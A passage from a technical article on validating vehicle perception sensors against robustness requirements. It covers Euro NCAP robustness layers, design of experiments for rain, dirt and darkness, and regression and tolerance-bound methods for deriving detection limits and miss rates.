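| Clutter | Another vehicle beside the stationary car | Same or better than the standard test | Manufacturer's data, track test on request |
| Night | 1 lux, with the stationary car's lights on | Any result except "red" | Manufacturer's data, track test on request |
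| Weather and dirt | Rain, fog, dirt, ice or moisture | Function remains available | Manufacturer's data |
| Low sun | Glare | Function remains available | Manufacturer's data |

Other layers vary the target's type, appearance, speed, acceleration and starting position. They also vary the driver's steering and the objects that partly hide a pedestrian or cyclist.

The requirement for night tests is easier to judge in metres. In the test at 60 km/h, "red" means the test car hits the stationary car at more than 30 km/h. With the braking, delay and margin assumed earlier, a car needs about 29 m to stop from 60 km/h and about 24 m to slow to 30 km/h. A camera that detects the obstacle 5 m too late to prevent a collision could therefore still pass the night test.

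No such conversion is possible for weather and dirt. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies street-light poles about 23 cm thick, 1.0 to 1.5 m from a pedestrian's path, but the frontal-collision protocol gives no rain rate, fog density or share of the lens that dirt must cover.

In its *Field Data Template* (2026), Euro NCAP asks manufacturers to support their weather claims with at least three clips of 3 to 5 seconds for each type of road user, showing that the system classifies it correctly. The template groups rain, fog and dirt in the same layer, with no request for separate clips of each. It has spaces for the detection rate and the false-braking rate, but manufacturers may leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive. The stated aim is to check that manufacturers made reasonable efforts to validate the function, not to hold them to "prescribed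 perception KPIs" (performance figures). Some loss of performance is acceptable if the function remains at least partly available and the manufacturer can justify the loss.

According to Palao, Schram and colleagues in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, a working group of test laboratories, carmakers and technical experts spent three years choosing the layers, using crash data, published research and trial tests. The group looked for variations that matter in real crashes, challenge current systems and allow laboratories to repeat the test. The need for repeatable tests helps explain why it defined angles and poles precisely but left weather to the manufacturers. The paper doesn't derive any of the limits from an accepted rate of injury.

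The group had good reason to go beyond the standard scenarios, because in early tests some cars that scored well in simple scenarios braked much less effectively after the researchers added traffic cones or a parked car. But the layers account for only about 10% of the score for frontal collisions, so a manufacturer could make no weather claim and still get a high score. The track tests also apply only one layer at a time, so they miss interactions between layers. Developers who want a fuller list could start from Japan's catalogue of perception disturbances.

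### How the layers affected a radar and a camera

A car can pass a robustness layer because its sensors work well or because its software makes up for their weaknesses. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues tried to isolate the sensors' contribution in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*. They fitted a saloon with a production-series radar in the front grille and an automotive-grade camera on the windscreen, both with built-in object detection. Driving robots repeated the approaches, and satellite positioning gave the target's true position to within 2 cm. The researchers recorded how often each sensor detected the target at different distances, and the errors in its estimates of the target's position and speed.

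| Layer | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Night | Much lower detection rate, and worse distance and speed estimates | No significant effect |
| Heading | Lower detection rate at 100 to 150 m, and worse distance estimates within 100 m | Different sideways position error for a stationary car |
| Clutter | No significant effect | Small difference in distance error for a stationary car |
| Target speed | No significant effect | Small difference in distance error for oncoming cars |
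| Target acceleration or starting position | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The camera depends on visible light, so darkness affected it far more than the radar, which sends out its own signal. In tests where a car crossed from the side, usually neither sensor detected it early enough for the researchers to judge the layers. Both sensors faced forwards and weren't suited to that task.

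The heading result matters for the partly blocked lane, where the stationary car may be at an angle. If the approaching car needs 30 m to stop, failing to detect the stationary car at 120 m hardly matters, but misjudging its distance at close range does. If the camera placed the stationary car 3 m too far away (an invented figure), the approaching car would brake 3 m too late. A floor set only on the detection rate would not limit this error.

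Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without fitting more accurate sensors. That may hold for the layers that vary the target's movement, but it doesn't follow from their study for weather. They didn't test rain, fog, dirt, sun glare or changes in the target's appearance, and they expect the layers left to field data to have a significant effect. They also tested only one camera and one radar, so the results show which layers deserve attention but can't set a floor for other sensors.

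### Sensors that protect people near machines

A factory robot's builder can use IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 technical specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers safety-related sensors that protect people, including systems that combine several sensors. The sensor's manufacturer specifies what the sensor can detect, with what confidence and under what environmental conditions, while the machine's risk assessment determines how dependable the sensor must be. The specification doesn't set one detection distance for all machines.

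This division of work leaves a gap if the robot operates outside the conditions the manufacturer specified. In the earlier example, the robot could tolerate a position uncertainty of 0.28 m at full speed and 0.73 m at half speed. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees 0.2 m with a clean lidar cover but gives no figure for a dusty one. The builder can't assume that the robot is safe at either speed with a dusty cover. Someone has to measure the position error and the missed detections in that condition, or the robot has to stop until someone cleans the cover.

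## Designing the experiment

The factor table for the lens experiment has 324 combinations of levels, and each would need repeats because detection distance varies from one approach to the next. Engineers can test far fewer combinations if they choose them well. Werling and colleagues at BMW explain how to choose them using a smaller experiment on the partly blocked lane, in which the response is the detection distance of one sensor channel.

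| Factor | Low (−1) | High (+1) | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁, object's offset | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | A larger offset leaves more of the object visible |
| *x*₂, object's orientation | 0° | 30° | A turned object reflects less signal |
| *x*₃, car's own speed | 8 m/s | 17 m/s | The car travels further before the software reports |
| *x*₄, rain | 0 mm/h | 3 mm/h | Drops weaken the signal |

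Coding the levels as −1 and +1 puts all four factors on one scale. The test results are simulated from a known formula:

*y* = 3 + *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ − 2*x*₂*x*₃ + noise

The noise has a standard deviation σ of 1. Rain has no effect, and the effect of orientation depends on speed. The formula isn't realistic (*y* rises with speed, although the example's engineers expected it to fall), so *y* is best read as a score in arbitrary units. The formula is useful because anyone can check which experiment recovers it.

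### One factor at a time

The engineers in the example start with every factor at its low level, then raise each one in turn and put it back. This gives five settings, and they run each one 20 times, for 100 runs in total. They conclude that offset and speed matter and that orientation and rain probably don't.

The engineers are right about rain but wrong about orientation. In the formula, the coefficient of orientation is −2 − 2*x*₃, which is 0 at low speed (*x*₃ = −1) and −4 at high speed (*x*₃ = +1). They turned the object only while the car was driving slowly, so they could not have seen the effect. The table gives the average *y* with offset and rain at their low levels.

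| Orientation | 8 m/s | 17 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1 | 9 |
| 30° | −1 | 1 |

The experiment covers every cell except the bottom right. Adding the separate effects of speed and orientation predicts a 9 there, but the true value is 1. The speed coefficient also comes out as 5 instead of 3, because the engineers varied speed only with the object facing straight ahead. Repeating the same tests would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't correct them.

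### Every combination

A full two-level factorial design tests all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of the four factors' levels. In the design table, the first column alternates between −1 and +1, and the sign changes every two rows in the second column, every four in the third and every eight in the fourth. Running each combination six times takes 96 runs. This time the analysis shows the effects of offset, speed and orientation, as well as the interaction between orientation and speed.

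It is also more precise, despite using four fewer runs. A coefficient is half the difference between the average at the high level and the average at the low level. In the first experiment, that comparison involves 20 runs on each side and ignores the other 60, so the standard error is

½ √(σ²/20 + σ²/20) = σ/√40 ≈ 0.16σ

In the factorial, every factor is high in 48 runs and low in the other 48, so each run helps to estimate every effect:

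½ √(σ²/48 + σ²/48) = σ/√96 ≈ 0.10σ

The confidence intervals should therefore be about 35% narrower, and Werling and colleagues report a reduction of about 33% in their simulated data. The one-at-a-time experiment would need 240 runs to match the factorial's precision, and it still would not measure the interaction.

Engineers can use the same arithmetic to plan the number of runs. The 95% interval for the difference between a factor's low and high levels is about ±3.92σ/√*n*, where *n* is the total number of runs. If detection distance varies between identical approaches with a standard deviation of 5 m, 96 runs give the difference to within 2 m. Narrowing that to 1 m takes 384 runs. Enough runs can show that a factor's effect is too small to matter, but no number can prove that it is exactly zero. When a factor's effect is in doubt, Werling and colleagues keep the factor or run more tests.

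Interactions of this kind also occur with real sensors. In *A Method for the Characterization of Perception Sensors*, Stowe, Beale and colleagues drove a sensor-equipped car behind a target car on a track with rain towers. Moving the target sideways had little influence on the camera's distance error in dry weather but did affect it in rain. Engineers who varied the sideways position only in dry weather would have dropped it from the list of factors.

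### Fractions and what they confound

Even with only two levels per factor, a full factorial doubles in size with each new factor, so the six lens factors would need 64 settings. A fractional factorial tests a chosen part of the full set. In the BMW example, the engineers could run only the eight settings in which *x*₄ = *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃.

| Offset | Orientation | Speed | Rain | Orientation × speed | Offset × rain |
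|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | + | + |
| + | − | − | + | + | + |
| − | + | − | + | − | − |
| + | + | − | − | − | − |
| − | − | + | + | − | − |
| + | − | + | − | − | − |
| − | + | + | − | + | + |
| + | + | + | + | + | + |

The last two columns are identical, so engineers would find the interaction with its coefficient of −2 but couldn't tell whether it was between orientation and speed or between offset and rain. Statisticians call such effects confounded. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives the simplest case, four runs of a chemical process in which the hotter runs always have less catalyst, so nobody can tell whether heat or catalyst changed the yield. In a fractional factorial, engineers at least know in advance which effects they can't separate, and here they could run the other eight settings later to separate these two.

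The half-fraction also confounds each main effect with the interaction among the other three factors. Engineers usually accept this because such interactions tend to be small in physical systems, but that isn't always true of trained models, as a later section explains.

A design's resolution describes how serious its confounding is. At resolution III, main effects are confounded with two-factor interactions. At resolution IV, main effects are not confounded with two-factor interactions, but some of those interactions are confounded with each other, as in the table. At resolution V, engineers can estimate all main effects and two-factor interactions separately. SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure*, a guide to statistical software, recommends resolution V if resources allow, and otherwise resolution IV with further runs to separate any interactions that turn out to matter.

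A resolution III design needs few settings, but it can make an interaction between two factors look like the effect of a third. MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* includes one that tests seven factors in eight settings, a sixteenth of the full 128. Suppose the BMW engineers added clouding of the lens cover to their eight settings, with the same pattern of signs as the orientation × speed column. Clouding would then get a coefficient of −2 even if it had no effect, and someone might spend months improving the cover needlessly.

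Very small designs are also vulnerable to lost runs. Stat-Ease's *Randomized Factorial Designs* warns that losing one run reduces a minimum-run resolution IV design to resolution III, so the software adds two spare runs by default. The spares are probably worth including on a track, where a lost satellite signal can spoil a run.

Recordings from ordinary driving can confound factors more than any of these designs. If drivers slow down whenever it rains, rain and speed change together, and thousands of hours of such data may be less useful for separating their effects than 96 planned runs. Werling and colleagues allow fleet data to replace the experiment for common scenarios but warn about strongly correlated factors.

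### Curvature

Testing a factor at two levels can only define a straight line between them. If detection distance holds steady up to 20% lens dirt and then collapses, a test at 0% and 30% will suggest a steady decline and underestimate the distance at 15%. The check that needs the fewest extra runs is to add centre points, which are runs with every factor halfway between its two levels. In the BMW example, the centre points have an offset of 1 m, an orientation of 15°, a speed of 12.5 m/s and rain of 1.5 mm/h.

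Suppose the 96 factorial runs average 42 m and six centre runs average 49 m. With a standard deviation of 5 m, the standard error of the difference is 5 × √(1/96 + 1/6) = 2.1 m, so a gap of 7 m is strong evidence that the response is curved. But the centre runs change all the factors at once, so they can't show which factor causes the curvature.

A central composite design answers that question with "star points", which move one factor to an extreme and leave the others at the centre. As Abaqus' *Central Composite Design Technique* explains, *n* factors need 2ⁿ + 2*n* + 1 settings, or 25 for the BMW example. JMP's *Central Composite Design* points out that engineers can add the centre and star points after seeing the factorial results. If they do so weeks later, they should also repeat some of the original settings, or a change in the weather may look like curvature.

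In the usual central composite design for four factors, the star points lie twice as far from the centre as the factorial's levels. For rain, this puts the lower star point at −1.5 mm/h, which is physically impossible. JMP lets users move the star points to the original limits, here 0 and 3 mm/h, so each factor has three levels instead of five.

In *Hyperparameter Tuning for Robust Autonomous Vehicle Vision*, De Ros (2025) first used a screening design to identify which settings mattered most in software that tracks objects in video, then tuned those settings with central composite designs. The same sequence would suit experiments whose factors are rain and dirt rather than software settings.

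The next table compares the number of settings before repeats.

| Design | Four BMW factors | Six lens factors | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 5 | 7 | Misses all interactions |
| Half-fraction | 8 | 32 | Misses curvature; with four factors, confounds interactions |
| Full two-level factorial | 16 | 64 | Misses curvature |
| Central composite on a half-fraction | Resolution too low | 45 | Fits only simple curves |
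| Central composite on a full factorial | 25 | 77 | Fits only simple curves |

The lens experiment could therefore shrink from 324 settings to 45. The middle level of dirt would have to move from 10% to 15% to fit the design, and the middle level of light from 20 to 100 lux, which is halfway between 1 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale.

### When some combinations are impossible

Some combinations of conditions are impossible, such as rain in a tunnel, and a test driver may refuse others, such as approaching an obstacle at full speed on a wet track. If the safety team bans 17 m/s in 3 mm/h of rain, 4 of the 16 settings in the BMW example can't be run. With the remaining 12, the team can't tell whether speed and rain interact, because no run has both at their high level.

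A computer program selects a D-optimal design from the possible combinations of settings. It swaps combinations in and out to make the joint uncertainty of all the coefficients as small as it can. The engineers would need to add some candidate combinations, such as 13 m/s in the rain, to estimate the effect of speed on wet runs too. A model with four main effects, six two-factor interactions and a constant has 11 coefficients, so the design needs at least 11 different combinations.

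According to ReliaSoft's *Optimal Custom Designs*, the main condition is that engineers must specify the model first. A design optimal for straight lines may contain no settings that could reveal a curve. Adding a few centre points guards against this, even though they make the design less efficient by the program's criterion. When all combinations are possible and the model contains only main effects and two-factor interactions, the full factorial is already D-optimal, so the program cannot improve on it.

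### When rain is slow to change

Engineers normally run the settings in random order. As Stat-Ease's *Randomized vs. Split-plot* explains, this protects against lurking variables, which are unrecorded factors that change during the test. If all the dry runs took place in the morning and all the wet ones in the afternoon, the effect of the lower afternoon sun could be mistaken for an effect of rain.

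Full randomisation also means setting every factor afresh before each run, even if its level stays the same. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to set the rain and 5 minutes to drive one approach. The 96 runs would take 96 × 25 minutes, or 40 hours. A split-plot design changes the rain less often. The engineers could schedule six wet and six dry periods in random order and, within each period, run all eight combinations of the other three factors, also in random order. This still gives six repeats of each of the 16 settings, but takes 12 × 20 + 96 × 5 minutes, or 12 hours.

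This design makes the effect of rain less certain, because each period has its own wind, water pressure and light, which affect all eight of its runs. The experiment therefore has 96 separate tests of speed but only 12 of rain. If periods and the runs within them both vary with standard deviation σ, the standard error for rain is √(σ²/12 + σ²/96) ≈ 0.31σ. An analysis that ignored the periods would give about 0.14σ for every factor. That is less than half the true standard error for rain, but more than the true 0.10σ for the other factors.

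Such a mistake can reverse the conclusions. Jones and Nachtsheim, in *Split-Plot Designs*, describe a test of four coatings on steel bars at three furnace temperatures. The experimenters heated the furnace six times, with four bars each time. The table gives the p-value for each factor, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect.

| Effect | Correct split-plot analysis | Analysis that ignores the furnace runs |
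|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.209 | 0.003 |
| Coating | 0.002 | 0.386 |
| Temperature × coating | 0.024 | 0.852 |

At the usual cut-off of 0.05, the wrong analysis shows a significant effect for temperature but not for the coatings, and the correct analysis reverses both results. The equivalent error in a sensor test would be to attribute an afternoon's poor results to rain and miss the effect of dirt on the lens. Jones and Nachtsheim add that randomizing the run order doesn't prevent the problem if the crew leaves the rain on between consecutive wet runs.

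Darkness changes even more slowly. A team that does all its night runs on two nights has only two separate tests of darkness, no matter how many runs it makes.

### Spreading the runs in simulation

In a simulator without random noise, repeating a setting gives exactly the same result, so repeats are a waste. Changing the rain is also free. Engineers can therefore give every run different levels, which helps if performance drops suddenly somewhere between the extremes. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, recommend such space-filling designs for AI systems because the relationship between factors and response is complicated. A common type is the maximin Latin hypercube:

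1. Divide each factor's range into as many equal slices as there are runs.
2. Place the runs so that every slice of every factor contains exactly one.
3. Generate many such arrangements, and choose one in which the closest runs are as far apart as possible.

For step 3, Zheng and colleagues give a formula that a computer can minimise:

[Σ 1/*d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)ᵏ]^(1/*k*)

The sum covers every pair of runs, and *d* is the distance between the two runs in a pair. When *k* is large, the closest pair contributes nearly all of the total, so the computer has to move those two runs apart to reduce it. With 100 runs, the BMW example would have 100 different rain rates between 0 and 3 mm/h and 100 different speeds.

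Space-filling designs can also handle factors that constrain one another. *Do-AIQ* (Lian, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested an algorithm that looks for wrong labels in training data. Some of its factors were the shares of each class of image, which had to add up to 1, and it spread the runs evenly over the combinations that met this constraint. The shares of a lens that are clean, muddy and wet must also add up to 100%.

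Space-filling designs are less attractive for track tests. They spread runs across each range, and runs near the middle add little information about a straight-line effect, so the standard error of that effect is √3 ≈ 1.7 times as large as with the same number of runs at the two ends. They also place few runs near the corners, which include the worst combination of rain, dirt and darkness.

### Where to run the tests

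| Setting | Cost | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test track | High for every run | Good for speed and position, limited for sun and wind | Real sensors at driving speed, often with artificial rain |
| Weather chamber | High to build, moderate per run | Best for physical rain and fog | Real sensors, but short distances and low speeds |
| Simulator | Low per run once it exists | Complete | Only as good as its model of the sensor |
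| Digitally degraded recordings | Lowest per run | Complete for the added degradation | Real scenes with artificial damage |

The track results of Stowe and colleagues show why realistic testing is worthwhile. A camera with a specified range of 250 m reached only 133 m in dry conditions and 116 m in rain. One short-range radar's range fell from 98 m to 25 m in rain, while another's hardly changed. The researchers mounted all the sensors on one car to expose them to the same conditions. They began with two to four levels per factor and planned to add more wherever the first results suggested a nonlinear effect or an interaction. They also warn that outside influences such as sunlight can make these tests hard to repeat.

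A chamber lets researchers control the weather but may be too small for the distances they need to test. Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, used an indoor facility in Germany that produces rain over an area of 50 m by 4 m. Its lightest rain, 16 mm/h, is more than five times the high level in the BMW example. A test vehicle drove towards stationary sensors from 20 m away at 15 to 20 km/h. This setup can be used to compare how rain and fog affect radar, lidar and cameras, but 20 m is too short to show whether a camera meets a floor of 30 m. Because the sensors are stationary, the test also leaves out the effects of sensor motion, such as drops hitting the lens at speed.

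Simulators can reproduce crashes and extreme weather without endangering anyone, but Zheng and colleagues consider physical tests necessary to check the simulators. Engineers can run several of the same settings in the simulator and on the track, including one that combines multiple factors at their worst levels. A factor that has no effect in simulation may be missing from the sensor model, so that result alone doesn't justify dropping it from the experiment.

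Digitally degrading recordings allows a more precise comparison than track tests because the same approach can be tested with and without the degradation. Suppose detection distance varies between approaches with a standard deviation of 4 m, but the loss caused by dirt varies with a standard deviation of only 1 m. Adding digital dirt to 10 recordings would then measure the average loss as precisely as 320 clean and 320 dirty approaches on a track. However, this measures only the effect of digital dirt. If real mud scatters light in a way the software doesn't copy, the estimate will be wrong for real mud, even if it is precise.

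A sensible order is to use the cheap settings to find promising factors and awkward combinations, then spend the track time on those.

### Replaying the recordings

Perception software changes too often to repeat all 96 approaches for every version. Werling and colleagues therefore record all the sensor measurements and the true positions of the objects during the track tests. Engineers then run each new version on the recordings and recalculate the detection distances. Because every version processes the same approaches, even small differences between versions are easy to detect.

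Replay can also take factors out of the track experiment. Werling and colleagues suggest adding an error to the car's own speed measurement during replay. In the lens experiment, engineers could also delete images during replay, which would leave five factors to set on the track. But replays of the same recording aren't separate drives, so the analysis has to treat them like runs from the same rain period.

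Replay stops being valid when the new software or hardware would have produced different recordings:

- **The sensor has changed.** Werling and colleagues use data from older cars to learn how often scenarios occur, but not to predict how well a new generation of sensors will perform in them.
- **The software controls the sensor.** Sezgin and colleagues suspect that their camera's automatic exposure, which lengthened at night, helped to blur the images. A new version that chose a shorter exposure would have received sharper images, and replay can't create them.
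- **The recording contains only finished results.** Some of the sensors that Stowe and colleagues tested report a list of objects and not the raw signal, so there is nothing for a new detector to process.
- **The car would have moved differently.** If the new version brakes at 40 m, the recorded images from 39 m onwards belong to a drive that wouldn't have happened. The detection distance itself is still valid if the old and new versions would have driven identically up to that point.
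- **The recording ends too early.** If the safety driver steered away at 20 m and the new version still hadn't detected the car, engineers know only that its detection distance is less than 20 m.
- **The computer is different.** A powerful office machine may process every image, while the one in the car drops some when it is busy.

Developers who repeatedly use the same 96 approaches to choose between versions also risk tuning the software to those approaches, so they should reserve some for testing the final version.

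### Design errors and their symptoms

Some of these errors appear in the regression diagnostics in the next section, but engineers can find others only by comparing the results with the test log or running an extra check.

| Error | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| Changing one factor at a time | A check run with several factors at their high levels lands far from the prediction |
| Changing two factors together | The software drops one of them or gives both very wide intervals |
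| Using too low a resolution | An implausible factor seems important, then loses its effect in follow-up runs |
| Testing only two levels of a curved effect | Centre runs lie consistently above or below the prediction |
| Choosing levels too close together | Every interval includes zero, even for factors known to matter |
| Starting the approach too close | Many runs share the same detection distance, because the sensor finds the object in the first image |
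| Running the settings in a convenient order | Errors drift steadily through the day |
| Ignoring rain periods | Rain has a suspiciously narrow interval, and errors within a period resemble one another |
| Counting replays as new drives | Intervals keep shrinking although nobody has driven another approach |
| Trusting one test setting | The same combination gives clearly different distances in the simulator and on the track |

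## Fitting the response model and reading off the limit

The tests give engineers a table of conditions and detection distances. To find a limit from it, such as the heaviest rain in which the camera still detects the stationary car in time, they fit a response model to the data, set the predicted distance equal to the floor, and solve for the rain rate.

### BMW's regression

Werling and colleagues fit a response model for one sensor in the partly blocked lane. In their example, test drivers re-enact the encounter 1,000 times on a track, with speeds and positions drawn at random from patterns in the fleet data. The engineers set aside the encounters in which the sensor missed the car completely, and fit the rest with

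ln(detection distance) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂|*x*₂| + β₃*x*₃ + ε

Here *x*₁ is the stationary car's offset, *x*₂ its orientation and *x*₃ the approaching car's speed. The bars around *x*₂ mean that turning the car 10° to the left has the same effect as turning it 10° to the right. The last term, ε, is normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ. The software finds the coefficients that make the observed distances most probable. With normal noise, these coefficients minimise the sum of the squared differences between measured and predicted log-distances.

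Taking the logarithm of the distance turns each effect into a percentage. With a coefficient of −0.05 per mm/h of rain, each extra mm/h shortens the distance by about 5%, whether the camera started at 60 m or 30 m. The model also can't predict a negative distance. If the scatter grows in proportion to the distance, as it often does, the logarithm makes it roughly constant.

### Checking the residuals

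A residual is the measured log-distance minus the predicted one. Werling and colleagues check the model's assumptions with four kinds of plot.

| Plot | Pattern if the model fits | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Log-distance against each factor | Straight trend | A curve, so the model needs another term |
| Sorted residuals against the values a normal distribution would give (a Q-Q plot) | Straight line | Ends that bend away, so extreme distances are more common than the model predicts |
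| Residuals against predicted values | Even band | A funnel, so the scatter depends on the conditions |
| Residuals in the order of testing | No pattern | Drift or clusters, so the runs aren't independent |

Their example passes all four, but Q-Q plots take practice to read. Scholz (2008), in *Applications of the Noncentral t–Distribution*, shows that samples of eight from a normal distribution can look strongly curved, and that the ends of the plot stray from a straight line even in large samples. Scholz suggests generating normal samples of the same size to learn what chance variation looks like, and always running a formal test alongside the plot.

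Neither check provides much evidence about rare, very short distances. Of 100 residuals, only about one falls in the lowest 1%, the part of the distribution that determines a 99% limit. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2016) warn in *Zuverlässigkeitsanalyse umfelderfassender Sensorik*, a German paper on vehicle sensor reliability, that the normal distribution probably doesn't describe extreme measurement errors correctly. They suggest keeping only the largest error in each block of, say, five minutes and fitting a distribution designed for extremes.

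The same paper shows that scatter can change unnoticed. The researchers parked a car 37.84 m from a wooden wall and warmed its lidar with a heating mat for about 25 minutes. A plot of the position errors over time showed no obvious effect. They then divided the data into 50 blocks of 30 seconds and fitted a hierarchical regression, which gives each block its own random effect because errors within a block share the same conditions. Across the tested temperatures, the standard deviation of the position error rose by 46% on average. Even at a fixed temperature, unrecorded influences multiplied it by 0.66 to 1.52 in 95% of blocks. This was one short test of a stationary sensor, so the 46% shouldn't be applied to other lidars, but the result is a good reason to model the scatter as well as the average.

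If the floor limits both position and velocity errors, their residuals also need a joint model. Werling and colleagues found that the two were correlated for their camera, which calculates velocity from changes in an object's position.

### What an R² of 0.48 leaves unexplained

BMW's regression has a coefficient of determination (R²) of about 0.48, which means that offset, orientation and speed explain just under half the variance in log-distance. The remaining standard deviation is √0.52, or about 72%, of the original, so knowing all three factors for the next encounter narrows the likely range of log-distances by only about 28%.

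The remaining variation, or noise, may come from the stationary car's colour, the angle of the sun or anything else missing from the equation. Werling and colleagues keep this noise in the risk simulation. For each simulated encounter, they calculate the predicted log-distance, add randomly drawn noise, and convert the result back to metres. Without the noise, the simulation would leave out most unusually late detections.

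A higher R² doesn't necessarily mean the sensor is safer. In the invented example below, R² is about 0.68 if the tests cover rain rates evenly from 0 to 20 mm/h, but only 0.34 if they stop at 10 mm/h, even though the camera and its scatter are the same. To compare the camera with a floor, engineers need σ, which they can't work out from R² alone.

### A worked limit for rain

Suppose a team tests the camera in 0 to 20 mm/h of rain, with the approaching car always at 17 m/s. All the numbers in this example are invented except the floor of 30.1 m, which comes from the earlier stopping-distance calculation. The fitted model is

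ln *d* = 4.2 − 0.05*r* + ε, with σ = 0.20

where *d* is the detection distance in metres and *r* is the rain rate in mm/h. In dry weather, the median distance is e^4.2, or 67 m.

The logarithm of 30.1 is 3.405. The median reaches the floor when 4.2 − 0.05*r* = 3.405, which gives *r* = 15.9 mm/h. But at that rain rate, half of all detections come too late. For 99% of detections to be early enough, the median has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the floor:

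4.2 − 0.05*r* − 2.33 × 0.20 = 3.405

This gives *r* = 6.6 mm/h, where the median distance is 48 m. The limit depends heavily on the share of detections that must meet the floor.

| Share that must meet the floor | Heaviest rain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9 mm/h |
| 90% | 10.8 mm/h |
| 99% | 6.6 mm/h |
| 99.9% | 3.5 mm/h |
| 99.99% | 1.0 mm/h |

The last two rows rely on the tail of the normal distribution, where a test of this size has almost no data. They are therefore extrapolations, even though their rain rates are within the tested range.

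The limit is also sensitive to σ. If the scatter were 46% larger, like that of the warmed lidar, the median would still cross the floor at 15.9 mm/h, but the 99% limit would fall from 6.6 to 2.3 mm/h. A team that plotted only the average distance against rain would miss this.

### Including the uncertainty in the coefficients

The calculation so far treats 4.2, −0.05 and 0.20 as exact, but they are estimates from a limited number of approaches. If the team repeated the experiment, it would get slightly different values and a different limit, and roughly half of such experiments would put the limit too high.

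*Predictive Interval Models for Non-parametric Regression* (2014) describes the usual form of this mistake, taking the fitted line plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations as a range that contains 95% of results. A tolerance bound corrects it by allowing for the uncertainty in the estimates. In the rain example, the team wants a distance that, with 95% confidence, at least 99% of detections exceed. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) explains that a one-sided tolerance bound is a confidence bound on a single quantile, here the first percentile of the detection distances.

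The calculation replaces 2.33 with a larger factor *k*, so the bound on ln *d* is 4.2 − 0.05*r* − 0.20*k*. For a straight-line model fitted to *n* approaches,

*k* = √*h* × *t*, where *h* = 1/*n* + (*r* − r̄)² / Σ(*r*ᵢ − r̄)²

Here r̄ is the average rain rate in the tests, and *h* measures how uncertain the fitted line is at rain rate *r*. It is smallest at the centre of the data and grows towards the edges. The number *t* is the 95th percentile of a noncentral t-distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom and a noncentrality of 2.33/√*h*. Scholz defines this distribution as a shifted normal variable divided by an independent estimate of spread, which suits the problem because both the line and σ could be wrong. R Documentation's *(Multiple) Linear Regression Tolerance Bounds* describes a ready-made function for this calculation, whose defaults are the same 99% and 95%.

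The next table assumes that the team divides its approaches equally among 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 mm/h and gets the same three estimates each time.

| Approaches | Heaviest rain with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 mm/h |
| 100 | 5.1 mm/h |
| 400 | 5.9 mm/h |
| Unlimited | 6.6 mm/h |

With 100 approaches, *k* is 2.71 and the limit drops by 1.5 mm/h. Quadrupling the number of tests recovers about half of that drop. Software often draws a confidence band around the fitted line, which is easy to confuse with a tolerance bound. With 100 approaches, the lower edge of a 95% confidence band reaches the floor at about 15.1 mm/h, but this limit applies to the median, so nearly half the detections could still come too late.

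The team could avoid assuming a normal distribution by testing at a single rain rate. If 299 approaches at 5 mm/h all meet the floor, the team can be 95% confident that at least 99% of future approaches at that rate will too, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The regression gets a similar result from 100 approaches by using the results at other rain rates and assuming the shape of the scatter, but that result is valid only if the regression's assumptions hold.

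With several factors, the limit becomes a boundary. A camera might tolerate 5 mm/h of rain with a clean lens but only 2 mm/h with 10% of the lens covered in dirt. Drug manufacturers have a similar problem when they decide how far several process settings may vary together. *A Method for Finding a Design Space as Linear Combinations* (2023) searches for acceptable ranges using tolerance intervals. Because the search has to calculate the intervals repeatedly, the paper fits a second, simpler regression to their widths.

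A tolerance bound usually applies to one condition at a time. That is enough for a single rain limit. But if a team reads a separate limit for each of ten speeds from the same model, the chance that at least one is too high can be well above 5%. Simultaneous bounds, which are wider, cover all ten together.

### Complete misses

The regression doesn't include encounters in which the detector never reported the car, so the 99% applies only to detections. Werling and colleagues estimate the probability of a complete miss separately, with the rule mentioned earlier:

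(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

They also suggest counting an extremely large error as a miss, since its consequences could be just as bad. The formula assumes that every encounter has the same probability of a miss and that misses are independent. It also assumes that, before testing, every miss rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. The test results update this uniform prior to a beta distribution, and the formula gives that distribution's mean.

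With no misses in 1,000 encounters, the estimate is 1/1,002, or about 1 in 1,000. Werling and colleagues give this figure correctly in their introduction, but in a later example they print it as 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000, and make the same error for the two other sensors. An engineer who copied the later figures would wrongly conclude that the whole system meets its limit of 1 failure in 2 million encounters. With two-out-of-three voting and independent failures, those figures give about 1 failure in 9 million encounters, while the correct figures give a rate about 22 times the limit, as calculated earlier.

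The estimate is an average, so the true rate could well be higher. After 1,000 encounters without a miss, the same calculation gives a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above the estimate of 1 in 1,002. The upper limit with 95% confidence is about 3 in 1,000.

If the miss rate depends on a known condition, Werling and colleagues advise splitting the data and applying the formula to each part. Suppose none of the 1,000 encounters was a miss and 50 of them took place in rain. The estimates are then 1 in 952 for dry weather and 1 in 52 for rain. The rain estimate is higher only because there were fewer tests, but at about 1.9% it already exceeds the limit for a team that allows late detections and misses combined in no more than 1% of rainy encounters. That team needs at least 98 rainy encounters without a miss to bring the estimate down to 1%, and more to leave room for late detections.

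Once the miss rate is low enough, the two results combine as

P(failure) = P(miss) + [1 − P(miss)] × P(late, if detected)

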